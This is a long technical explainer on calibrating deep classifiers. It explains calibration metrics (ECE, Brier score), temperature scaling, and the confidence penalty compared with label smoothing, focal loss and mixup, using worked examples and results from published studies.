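# Mixup training and confidence penalties as ways to calibrate deep classifiers

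## What calibration is and how it is measured

Mixup training and the confidence penalty are two methods for training deep neural networks that classify images, text or other data. The network outputs a probability for every class, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Ordinary training often makes this confidence too high. Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples and of their labels. The confidence penalty penalizes outputs that put nearly all the probability on one class. Both methods lower confidence, and whether that helps depends on how confidence compares with the share of predictions that are correct.

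A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Calibration matters most when somebody relies on the model's confidence to make a decision. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, while high uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a network that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%.

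### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. Three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0 get probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to all three doesn't change them. Widening the gaps makes the probabilities more extreme. With logits of 8, 4 and 0, the first class gets 98.2%.

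Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.10 (in natural logarithms). The first set of logits above gives an entropy of 0.44, and the doubled set gives 0.09.

Training compares these probabilities with a label, which is usually one-hot, meaning 1 for the true class and 0 for all the others. The usual loss is cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood. For a one-hot label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. "Standard training" below means cross-entropy on unmixed examples with one-hot labels.

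### Why training keeps raising confidence

A network classifies an example correctly when it gives the true class the largest probability. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling beyond that point as the probability of the true class rises, and it would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits.

In the three-class example, if the first class is the true one, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 without changing the prediction. If the second class is the true one, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. Late in training, the network gets almost every training example right, so the optimizer can keep reducing the training loss just by making the weights and logits bigger. On new data, some predictions are wrong, and bigger logits increase the loss on those.

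*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) tracks this process in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The loss on test images began to rise after 150 passes through the data, when the training schedule cut the step size. The rise came entirely from images the network misclassified. Entropy fell for both right and wrong predictions, so the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes too, and its calibration got worse over the same period.

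Stopping training early may limit overconfidence, but it can also sacrifice accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was rising and it was becoming more overconfident.

This mechanism explains why confidence rises, but it does not fully explain miscalibration. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that logit gaps can keep growing after training errors vanish, but that calibration worsens only where confidence grows without a matching gain in correctness. More confidence improves calibration in a network that starts out underconfident.

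### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the test predictions into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are correct, so their accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other forty have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 are correct, so their accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

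The first group is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between them because its formula takes absolute values. If the first group's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, both groups are underconfident. Average confidence falls from 78% to 66%, against an accuracy of 74%, yet the ECE is still exactly 8%. This is a serious limitation for evaluating methods that mainly lower confidence, because a network can go from overconfident to underconfident while its ECE hardly changes. It is therefore necessary to also compare average confidence with accuracy, or to plot accuracy against confidence for each bin (a reliability diagram).

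ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. With equal widths, most of a trained network's predictions fall into the top few bins, so those bins largely determine the ECE. Errors within a wide bin can also cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the predictions are at 35%, half are at 65%, and the true rate is 50% for both halves. The average confidence is 50%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 15 percentage points.

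Small samples have the opposite effect and bias the estimate upward. When a bin holds few predictions, its measured accuracy is noisy, and because every gap counts as positive, the noise adds up across bins instead of cancelling. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) derives this bias and finds that it shrinks as the test set grows. The exact definition of calibration error uses no bins, but it can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and one always belongs to a class while the other never does. A predictor that gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated, but if the two predictions move even slightly apart, the error can jump from zero to almost 50%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this with a similar two-point example. So an ECE of 2% in one paper and 3% in another may differ for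 reasons unrelated to the networks.

ECE's worst fault is that a model can score perfectly even when its confidence carries no information about which predictions are wrong. If the network above, which is right 74% of the time, reported 74% confidence for every prediction, its ECE would drop to zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, describes this trick. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a forecaster who always answers 50% gets a measured ECE that tends to zero with more data, while one who reports the true probabilities gets at least 33%.

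Calibration is separate from the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, which expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), one model's stated confidence was nearly constant on clean images, and its reliability diagram looked the same as that of the model's internal confidence. Yet the stated confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 49% of the time, about chance, compared with 92% for the internal confidence.

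### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score catches the constant-confidence trick because it rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. With several classes, it sums the squared differences over the classes before averaging.

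Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecast is p. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p = q, so giving the true probability is best. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if the true probability is the only best answer. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) lists both the Brier score and cross-entropy as strictly proper. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is why a useless forecaster can get a perfect result on it.

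Here are the 100 predictions again, with the Brier score computed on whether each prediction was correct:

| Confidence of the sixty / of the forty | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 8% | 0.194 |
| 0.7 / 0.6 | 66% | 74% | 8% | 0.194 |
| 0.8 / 0.65 | 74% | 74% | 0% | 0.187 |
| 0.74 / 0.74 | 74% | 74% | 0% | 0.192 |

The last two rows tie on ECE, but the forecaster who distinguishes the easy group from the hard one has the better Brier score. The first two rows tie on both measures, so neither measure shows the direction of miscalibration. The constant forecaster narrowly beats the original network on Brier score because the network's miscalibration raises its score by more than its extra information lowers it.

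Berta and colleagues make this trade-off exact by splitting any proper loss into two parts. The calibration error could be removed by a suitable correction of the probabilities. The refinement error measures how poorly the outputs separate the classes, and no correction can reduce it. In the first row of the table, the calibration error is 0.007 and the refinement error is 0.187. When they trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and tracked both errors, the two reached their lowest points at different times, and neither was at its lowest when the total loss was. They advise training for refinement and correcting calibration afterwards.

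Minimizing cross-entropy can produce an overconfident network even though cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. The guarantee for proper scoring rules applies to the true distribution of the data, but training uses only a finite sample, which a large network can fit almost perfectly. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give overfitting as one likely reason for the overconfidence. They warn that it may not fully explain the problem, because theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration can either worsen or improve as models grow.

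### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into deep learning. It leaves the trained network's weights unchanged and fits a single positive number T, the temperature, on held-out labelled examples. The fitted T is the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples when all the logits are divided by T before the softmax. The logits for every new prediction are then divided by the same T.

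With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The top probability falls from 86.7% to 66.5% and entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability and lowers entropy. Dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is the largest, so the predicted class stays the same for every input and accuracy cannot change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one with this guarantee.

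T is easy to find because the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that minimum, the average entropy of the outputs equals the average loss on the held-out data, so the network is, on average, as uncertain as it should be given its results. If the held-out set is so small that the network makes no errors on it, the procedure drives T towards zero, making the network as confident as possible. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard, though that also rules out correcting an underconfident network.

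No single temperature can correct both errors in the worked example, where the predictions at 0.9 need to come down and those at 0.6 need to go up. The fitted temperature is also specific to the network and data used to fit it, and networks trained with mixup can be harder to rescale.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of such corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by improvement in Brier score. On most multiclass image tasks, a carefully regularized method with many more parameters ranked first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a close variant of temperature scaling ranked first, and plain temperature scaling still beat most of the other methods. Methods that sort predictions into bins scored well on ECE but often made the probabilities worse overall.

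### Overconfidence in 2017 and since

The 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues is why most people in the field assume that deep networks are overconfident. For most of the image and text classifiers they tested, ECE was between 4% and 10%. The 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%, while LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had 4.9% on the same images. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.3% and 2.0%, respectively. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

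Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found a different trend. Some of the newest and most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutions (small sliding filters) found in ResNets. They also tested whether more pretraining data could explain this. For the smallest model they tested, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left ECE after temperature scaling at about 1.85%. They concluded that architecture was a major factor.

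*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found all three underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6% compared with 2.1%. On four medical image datasets, the ranking of architectures changed again, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

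Only six models were tested, and they differ in architecture, pretraining and data augmentation, so Hekler and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these is responsible. Augmentation is a plausible cause, since mixup is itself a form of it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still describes the remaining miscalibration as usually overconfidence, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds large calibration errors in language models, particularly after reinforcement learning. As of 2026, then, overconfidence is a reasonable first guess for a network from standard training but a poor one for an image model with a heavily tuned training recipe. For a model like ConvNeXt, a method that lowers confidence further would make calibration worse.

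## The confidence penalty and its first tests

The confidence penalty adds one term to the training loss without changing the data or labels. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues tested it on large networks for images, text and speech in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017). The idea came from reinforcement learning, where researchers already rewarded entropy to keep a system from settling on one action too early. In classification, the penalty is meant to limit overfitting, since a network that puts all its probability on one class for every training example has often overfitted.

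### The loss and its gradient

For an input x with true class y, the loss is

−log p(y|x) − β·H(p)

The first term is cross-entropy, H is the entropy of the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because training minimizes the loss, subtracting entropy favors outputs that spread probability across classes. With β = 0, this is standard training.

The gradient shows how the loss changes with each logit, and the optimizer moves against it. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit of class i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For entropy, it is

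∂H/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(−log pᵢ − H)

The quantity −log pᵢ is large for unlikely classes, and the entropy H is its probability-weighted average over all classes. Raising the logit of a class whose −log pᵢ is above H therefore increases entropy, and raising the logit of the top class reduces it.

Suppose the network outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes, the first class is the true one, and β is 0.1. The entropy is 0.394, and the gradients are:

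| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.100 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Penalty | +0.026 | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| Total | −0.074 | +0.037 | +0.037 |

If we treat the logits as free parameters and take a step of size 1, standard training raises the first logit by 0.100. The penalty reduces this increase by about a quarter, to 0.074, so confidence still rises, but by less.

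The penalty row would be the same if class 2 were the true class, because entropy does not depend on the label. Cross-entropy would then push the first logit down by 0.9, and the penalty would push it down by another 0.026. So the penalty always lowers the top class's logit, but it opposes cross-entropy only when the network's prediction is right.

Early in training, a network should become more confident, and a penalty slows this down. Pereyra and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is annealing, which here means starting with a small β and increasing it as training goes on. The other applies the penalty only when entropy falls below a threshold Γ:

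−log p(y|x) − β·max(0, Γ − H(p))

In early experiments, the threshold made training converge faster but added a second number to tune. Results were similar without it in most cases, so the main experiments use the penalty without a threshold.

### Where confidence stops rising

Cross-entropy alone has no minimum at any finite logits, but the penalty creates one. Suppose the true class has probability p and the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally, which is the arrangement with the highest entropy for a given p. Cross-entropy pushes the true logit up with force 1 − p. Substituting these probabilities into the entropy gradient shows that the penalty pushes it down with force

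β·p·(1 − p)·ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p))

Setting the two forces equal and dividing by 1 − p gives the balance point:

β·p·ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)) = 1

The logarithm is just the gap between the true logit and each of the others. When p is close to 1, the gap therefore stops growing at about 1/β, which is 10 for β = 0.1. How much confidence a gap of 10 produces depends on how many other classes there are. Solving the equation numerically gives these limits on confidence:

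| Number of classes | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.995% | 90.2% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 67.9% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 45.4% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.8% | 32.4% | 18.4% |

At β = 0.1 the limit on confidence hardly matters for small numbers of classes, though the penalty still slows the rise in confidence during training. At β = 1 the limit is severe, and a network with 1,000 classes that fully minimized this loss would assign the correct class a probability of only 18.4% on its own training examples. A result for "the confidence penalty" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β and the number of classes.

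With ten classes and β = 1, a threshold of Γ = 0.3 would let confidence rise to about 95% before the penalty took effect, whereas without a threshold the penalty would stop it at 47.6%.

With the penalty, the loss is also no longer a proper scoring rule. Suppose that, for some type of input, one of two classes is correct 80% of the time. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 80%. Adding the penalty lowers the probability that minimizes the loss to 77.8% at β = 0.1 and to 65.5% at β = 1. The penalty therefore improves calibration only when this bias offsets overconfidence from some other source, such as overfitting.

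### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, an older method, changes the label instead of the loss. It spreads a share ε of the label's weight evenly over all K classes, so the true class gets 1 − ε + ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the true class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. Training then uses ordinary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the outputs equal the smoothed label. At the same ε, the limit on confidence is 95% for two classes and just over 90% for a thousand, so it depends much less on K than the penalty's limit does.

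The two methods are nonetheless closely related. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(a‖b) = Σ aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b generally changes its value. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K. Apart from constants, the two losses are:

- label smoothing: (1 − ε)·cross-entropy + ε·KL(u‖p)
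- confidence penalty: cross-entropy + β·KL(p‖u)

The second line follows because KL(p‖u) equals log K minus the entropy. Pereyra and colleagues pointed out this connection, but the minus sign before the divergence in their formula must be a misprint, since it would reward the network for moving away from the uniform distribution. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) write both terms with a plus in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, and define a family of penalties with label smoothing at one end and the confidence penalty at the other.

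The order of u and p matters most for unlikely classes. The outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) have the same confidence, but the second almost rules out the third class. From the first to the second, KL(p‖u) rises only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.77, while KL(u‖p) triples, from 0.93 to 2.77. At equal weights, the label smoothing term pushes the second output's third logit up about 375 times as hard as the penalty term does. Meister and colleagues prove that the label smoothing term becomes infinite if any class gets zero probability, whereas the penalty term stays finite.

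This could matter because the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. In an example from Pereyra and colleagues, a network that is shown a photograph of a BMW and gives "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion has learned more than a network that does the reverse. Label smoothing pulls both probabilities towards the same value. The confidence penalty would also make them equal at its exact minimum, but its pull on a class shrinks almost in proportion to the class's probability, so in practice the probability of "carrot" can stay near zero.

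The methods also differ in how they treat right and wrong predictions. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing holds down the top logit more on inputs the network probably gets right than on those it probably gets wrong, which can make the two harder to tell apart by confidence. The confidence penalty's gradient with respect to the logits depends only on the output, so it is the same for a right and a wrong prediction with identical probabilities.

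### Focal loss

Focal loss, which its inventors designed for detecting objects in images, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more likely:

−(1 − p(y|x))^γ · log p(y|x)

With γ = 3 and a true-class probability of 0.9, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by 0.001. Mukhoti and colleagues connect focal loss to the confidence penalty by proving that a general form of it is at least KL(q‖p) − γ·H(p), where q is the label. This lower bound is the confidence penalty's loss with γ in place of β.

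The resemblance is limited because a bound on a loss does not determine where its minimum is. With one-hot labels, focal loss is still lowest at 100% confidence, so it greatly slows the final rise in confidence but does not stop it. By their gradient formula, focal loss with γ = 3 leaves only 0.4% of the cross-entropy gradient at a true-class probability of 0.9. In the three-class example above, the penalty with β = 0.1 left 74%. When the network gives the true class a low probability, the focal gradient is larger than the cross-entropy gradient, so hard examples have more influence on training.

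Mukhoti and colleagues trained with focal loss, using γ = 5 when the true class had a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE was 17.5% with cross-entropy, 7.8% with label smoothing at ε = 0.05, and 4.5% with focal loss. After temperature scaling, it was 3.4% with cross-entropy, 4.0% with label smoothing, and 2.0% with focal loss, so only focal loss still improved on cross-entropy.

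On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, label smoothing turned their networks' overconfidence into underconfidence of about the same size. The ECE barely changed, from 15.3% with cross-entropy to 15.2% with label smoothing, but the best temperature fell from 1.4, which lowers confidence, to 0.7, which raises it.

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, treat all three methods as ways of pushing the gaps between logits towards zero, where every class would be equally likely. They propose allowing gaps up to a margin and penalizing only the excess, much as the entropy threshold does. They also varied the strength of label smoothing for a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. ECE went from 3.7% without smoothing to 3.2% at ε = 0.05, then to 6.5% at 0.1 and 18.0% at 0.3. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%, so tuning ε on accuracy would not have revealed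 the worse calibration.

### The 2017 tests

Pereyra and colleagues wanted better predictions and did not report calibration error. On images they compared three networks, all judged by test error:

| Test error | Dropout | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, the other two networks also used it. The network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had 40 layers.

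These gains are small. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the penalty classifies 11 more images correctly than dropout and 6 more than label smoothing, with a stated uncertainty of about 6 images on each result. The researchers gave no uncertainty for the CIFAR-10 figures. When they added data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), the penalty no longer improved accuracy, and neither did dropout or the other methods they tried. This seriously limits the result, because most image classifiers are trained with augmentation.

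A value of β that is good for accuracy can evidently be bad for calibration. Of the values tried on held-out data, the best was 1.0 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the limits on confidence are 47.6% and 99.96%. If an MNIST network reached the first limit, its confidence would be below 50% even though it got almost 99% of the digits right. The trained network may not have reached that limit, but a histogram in the paper shows that its probabilities were much more spread out than those of the dropout network, which were nearly all close to 0 or 1.

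Results outside images were mixed:

- **Language modelling.** The penalty worked best here, at β = 2. It reduced perplexity on a standard set of news text to 74.7, from 78.4 for the published baseline, while label smoothing reached 76.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so this was the one test that scored the probabilities themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** Label smoothing did better. On recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text, the word error rate fell from 14.2% to 11.3% with label smoothing and to 12.7% with the penalty.
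- **Translation.** Neither method made much difference once the network also used dropout.

Meister and colleagues later argued that the 2017 translation comparison covered too few strengths; it included only three for the penalty. With a finer search, they found that label smoothing and the penalty performed almost equally well. On one German–English dataset, the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations) was 35.7 without either method, 37.2 with label smoothing and 37.5 with the penalty. On two other datasets, label smoothing scored 0.1 higher than the penalty. They concluded that all the penalties in their family can perform about equally well if their strengths are tuned.

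### How well the penalty calibrates

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of networks trained with the penalty at β = 0.1 and got mixed results. On photographs of 200 bird species, ECE fell from 6.8% with cross-entropy to 5.6%, compared with 5.2% for label smoothing and 2.8% for their margin method. On Tiny-ImageNet, ECE rose slightly with one network and fell slightly with another. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, it stayed at about 23%, while label smoothing reduced it to 8%.

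Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2025) used the confidence penalty as a baseline in *PENEX*, which introduced a loss of the same name. The PENEX loss adapts the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than cross-entropy does, and an extra term keeps the logits from growing without limit. After training, the method multiplies the logits by a fixed factor, which in theory recovers the true probabilities given unlimited data.

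The table shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets, all in percent:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST | ImageNet | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.2 (78.5) | 28.7 (44.3) | 15.1 (82.6) | 20.0 (64.8) | 3.2 (96.7) |
| Label smoothing | 11.2 (78.9) | 14.7 (45.1) | 10.9 (82.9) | 15.9 (65.1) | 3.3 (97.0) |
| Confidence penalty | 13.0 (78.6) | 15.2 (44.9) | 11.0 (82.8) | 16.1 (64.1) | 5.0 (97.4) |
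| Focal loss | 11.7 (77.8) | 16.1 (42.8) | 11.2 (80.3) | 9.3 (64.7) | 5.1 (97.0) |
| PENEX | 10.9 (79.3) | 14.7 (46.0) | 10.0 (83.3) | 10.7 (59.0) | 3.4 (96.8) |

PathMNIST consists of tissue images. The penalty reduced ECE on all four image datasets, by a fifth to almost a half, but label smoothing did slightly better on each. Large calibration errors remained. The networks for the first three datasets were small and trained without augmentation, which helps explain the low accuracies and why the networks were so overconfident without either method.

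Kladny and colleagues tuned β between 0 and 10 on every dataset except ImageNet, where tuning would have taken too much computation. They used 0.1 there, the value Pereyra's team had chosen for CIFAR-10. This setting is stronger with a thousand classes than with ten, but it still allows 96.8% confidence. The penalty and label smoothing had nearly the same ECE, but the penalty had a better Brier score, 0.518 against 0.537, despite its lower accuracy. Label smoothing's Brier score was no better than cross-entropy's.

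On BBC News, a set of articles in five categories, the penalty made ECE worse, raising it to 5.0 points. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier with 97.4% accuracy can get at most 2.6 points of ECE from overconfidence. At least 2.4 of the 5.0 points must therefore come from underconfidence. The penalty still had the highest accuracy on this dataset and a better Brier score than cross-entropy (0.042 against 0.051), so its probabilities were more useful overall. The training set had only 200 articles, so small differences are weak evidence.

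An additional experiment with an 18-layer ResNet used the default strength of 0.1 for both the penalty and label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 4.2% with cross-entropy, 3.9% with the penalty and 9.6% with label smoothing. The network was about 95% accurate, so by the same reasoning much of label smoothing's error was underconfidence. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had an ECE of 16.3%, which label smoothing reduced to 10.7% and the penalty only to 15.7%. These results are roughly what one would expect from the limits on confidence, since β = 0.1 is a weak setting for these datasets and ε = 0.1 is a fairly strong one, so the experiment mostly compares two different strengths.

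### Penalties that change with the prediction

A fixed β penalizes confidence equally on every example, including those where high confidence is justified. Several losses from 2026 are designed to be more selective.

*Unsure but Certain* (2026) applies a version of the confidence penalty to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. It addresses the unjustified confidence these models can show when their input is corrupted. A separate detector, called a probe, uses the model's internal state to estimate how much the corruption affects each position in the text. The penalty at each position is weighted by that estimate multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct word, so confident, correct answers are barely penalized. This weight can be computed only during training, when the correct word is known.

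*FedLAS* (2026) adjusts label smoothing instead. It estimates the network's confidence from the size of its features, and changes the amount of smoothing to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but notes that the approach depends on feature size being a good guide to confidence.

In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) add an output class meaning "unknown". For each example, if the most likely wrong class has a higher probability than the unknown class, the loss includes a term that pushes the unknown class up, weighted by the difference between the two probabilities. Otherwise the term is zero. The loss also includes the focal factor, and it gradually replaces each label with a running average of the label and the network's past predictions. They prove a bound like the one for focal loss, with the same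 entropy term and an additional term for the unknown class.

On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, Socrates loss had an ECE of 3.5% and an accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 7.5% and 71.9% for focal loss, and 5.4% and 70.2% for a version of focal loss with varying γ. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues did not test the plain confidence penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the varying weight adds to it.

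A varying weight did not prevent overcorrection either. Fine-tuning a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 with Socrates loss gave 91.8% accuracy but left the network underconfident, with an ECE of 5.3%. A competing method based on contrastive learning, which trains the network to group similar examples together, reached 92.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.6%.

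## Mixup and its first calibration tests on images

Unlike the confidence penalty, mixup keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss and changes the training data. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *mixup* as a way to make classifiers more accurate. The first study to measure its effect on calibration came two years later.

### The procedure

Let x be an image and y its one-hot label. One step of mixup training goes like this:

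1. Draw two examples, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), at random from the training set.
2. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
3. Average the two images pixel by pixel, and average their labels with the same weight.
4. Run the network on the blended image and compute cross-entropy against the blended label.

In symbols, the blended example is

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

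Suppose the first image is a cat, the second is a dog, and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture gets brightness 170. The result looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it, and its label is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. This label has an entropy of 0.61 nats, compared with zero for a one-hot label.

The loss on this image is −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(dog). It is lowest when the network outputs exactly 70% cat and 30% dog, where it equals the label's entropy of 0.61. A network that outputs 99% cat and 1% dog has a loss of 1.39. The gradient on the cat logit is p(cat) − 0.7, so training lowers that logit whenever p(cat) is above 0.7. With a one-hot cat label, the gradient is p(cat) − 1, so training never lowers the cat logit.

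After training, the network classifies unmixed images, but the soft labels directly restrain its confidence only on blends. A flexible enough network could predict 70/30 on the blend and still give the original cat photograph 100%. The loss alone does not guarantee lower confidence on unmixed images, so experiments have to test for it.

Mixup adds almost no computation to training. Zhang and colleagues take each minibatch (the small group of examples that the network processes together), shuffle a copy of it, and blend the two with a single λ. They also tried blending three or more images at once, which took more computation and brought no further gain. Blending only images of the same class did not give the gains of ordinary mixup.

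### Training on the vicinity of each example

Standard training minimizes the average loss on the training examples. A large network can do that by memorizing them, and the loss doesn't constrain its behavior anywhere else. In 2000, Olivier Chapelle and colleagues proposed an alternative, vicinal risk minimization, which trains on points from a neighborhood, or vicinity, of each example. One way to do this is to add a little random noise to every image. Another is to flip and crop photographs, but this requires knowing which changes are harmless for the kind of data, and the label always stays the same.

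Mixup uses a different neighborhood, made up of the straight lines from each example to all the others, including those of other classes. The label changes steadily along each line. Zhang and colleagues argue that this encourages the network to behave linearly between training examples, so that its output changes gradually from one class to another.

Their strongest evidence that mixup hinders memorization comes from an experiment with wrong labels. They replaced half the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained an 18-layer ResNet. Standard training had a training error of only 0.6% on the random labels and finished with a test error of 44.6%. Mixup with α = 32 had a training error of 86% on the random labels and a test error of 12.7%. Overfitting is one likely source of overconfidence, so this result was a good reason to expect mixup to affect calibration too.

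### How α sets the strength

The density of the Beta(α, α) distribution is proportional to [λ(1 − λ)]^(α − 1). When α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When α is below 1, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so most blends consist almost entirely of one image. When α is above 1, the draws cluster around 1/2. As α approaches zero, mixup becomes standard training.

The table gives three consequences of this formula. The last column is for pairs from different classes.

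| α | Average weight of the dominant image | Blends in which it exceeds 90% | Average label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 81% | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 67% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 48% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 60% | almost none | 0.66 |

At α = 0.4, about half the blends are still more than 90% one image, compared with only a fifth at α = 1, where the network trains mostly on images whose labels are substantially split.

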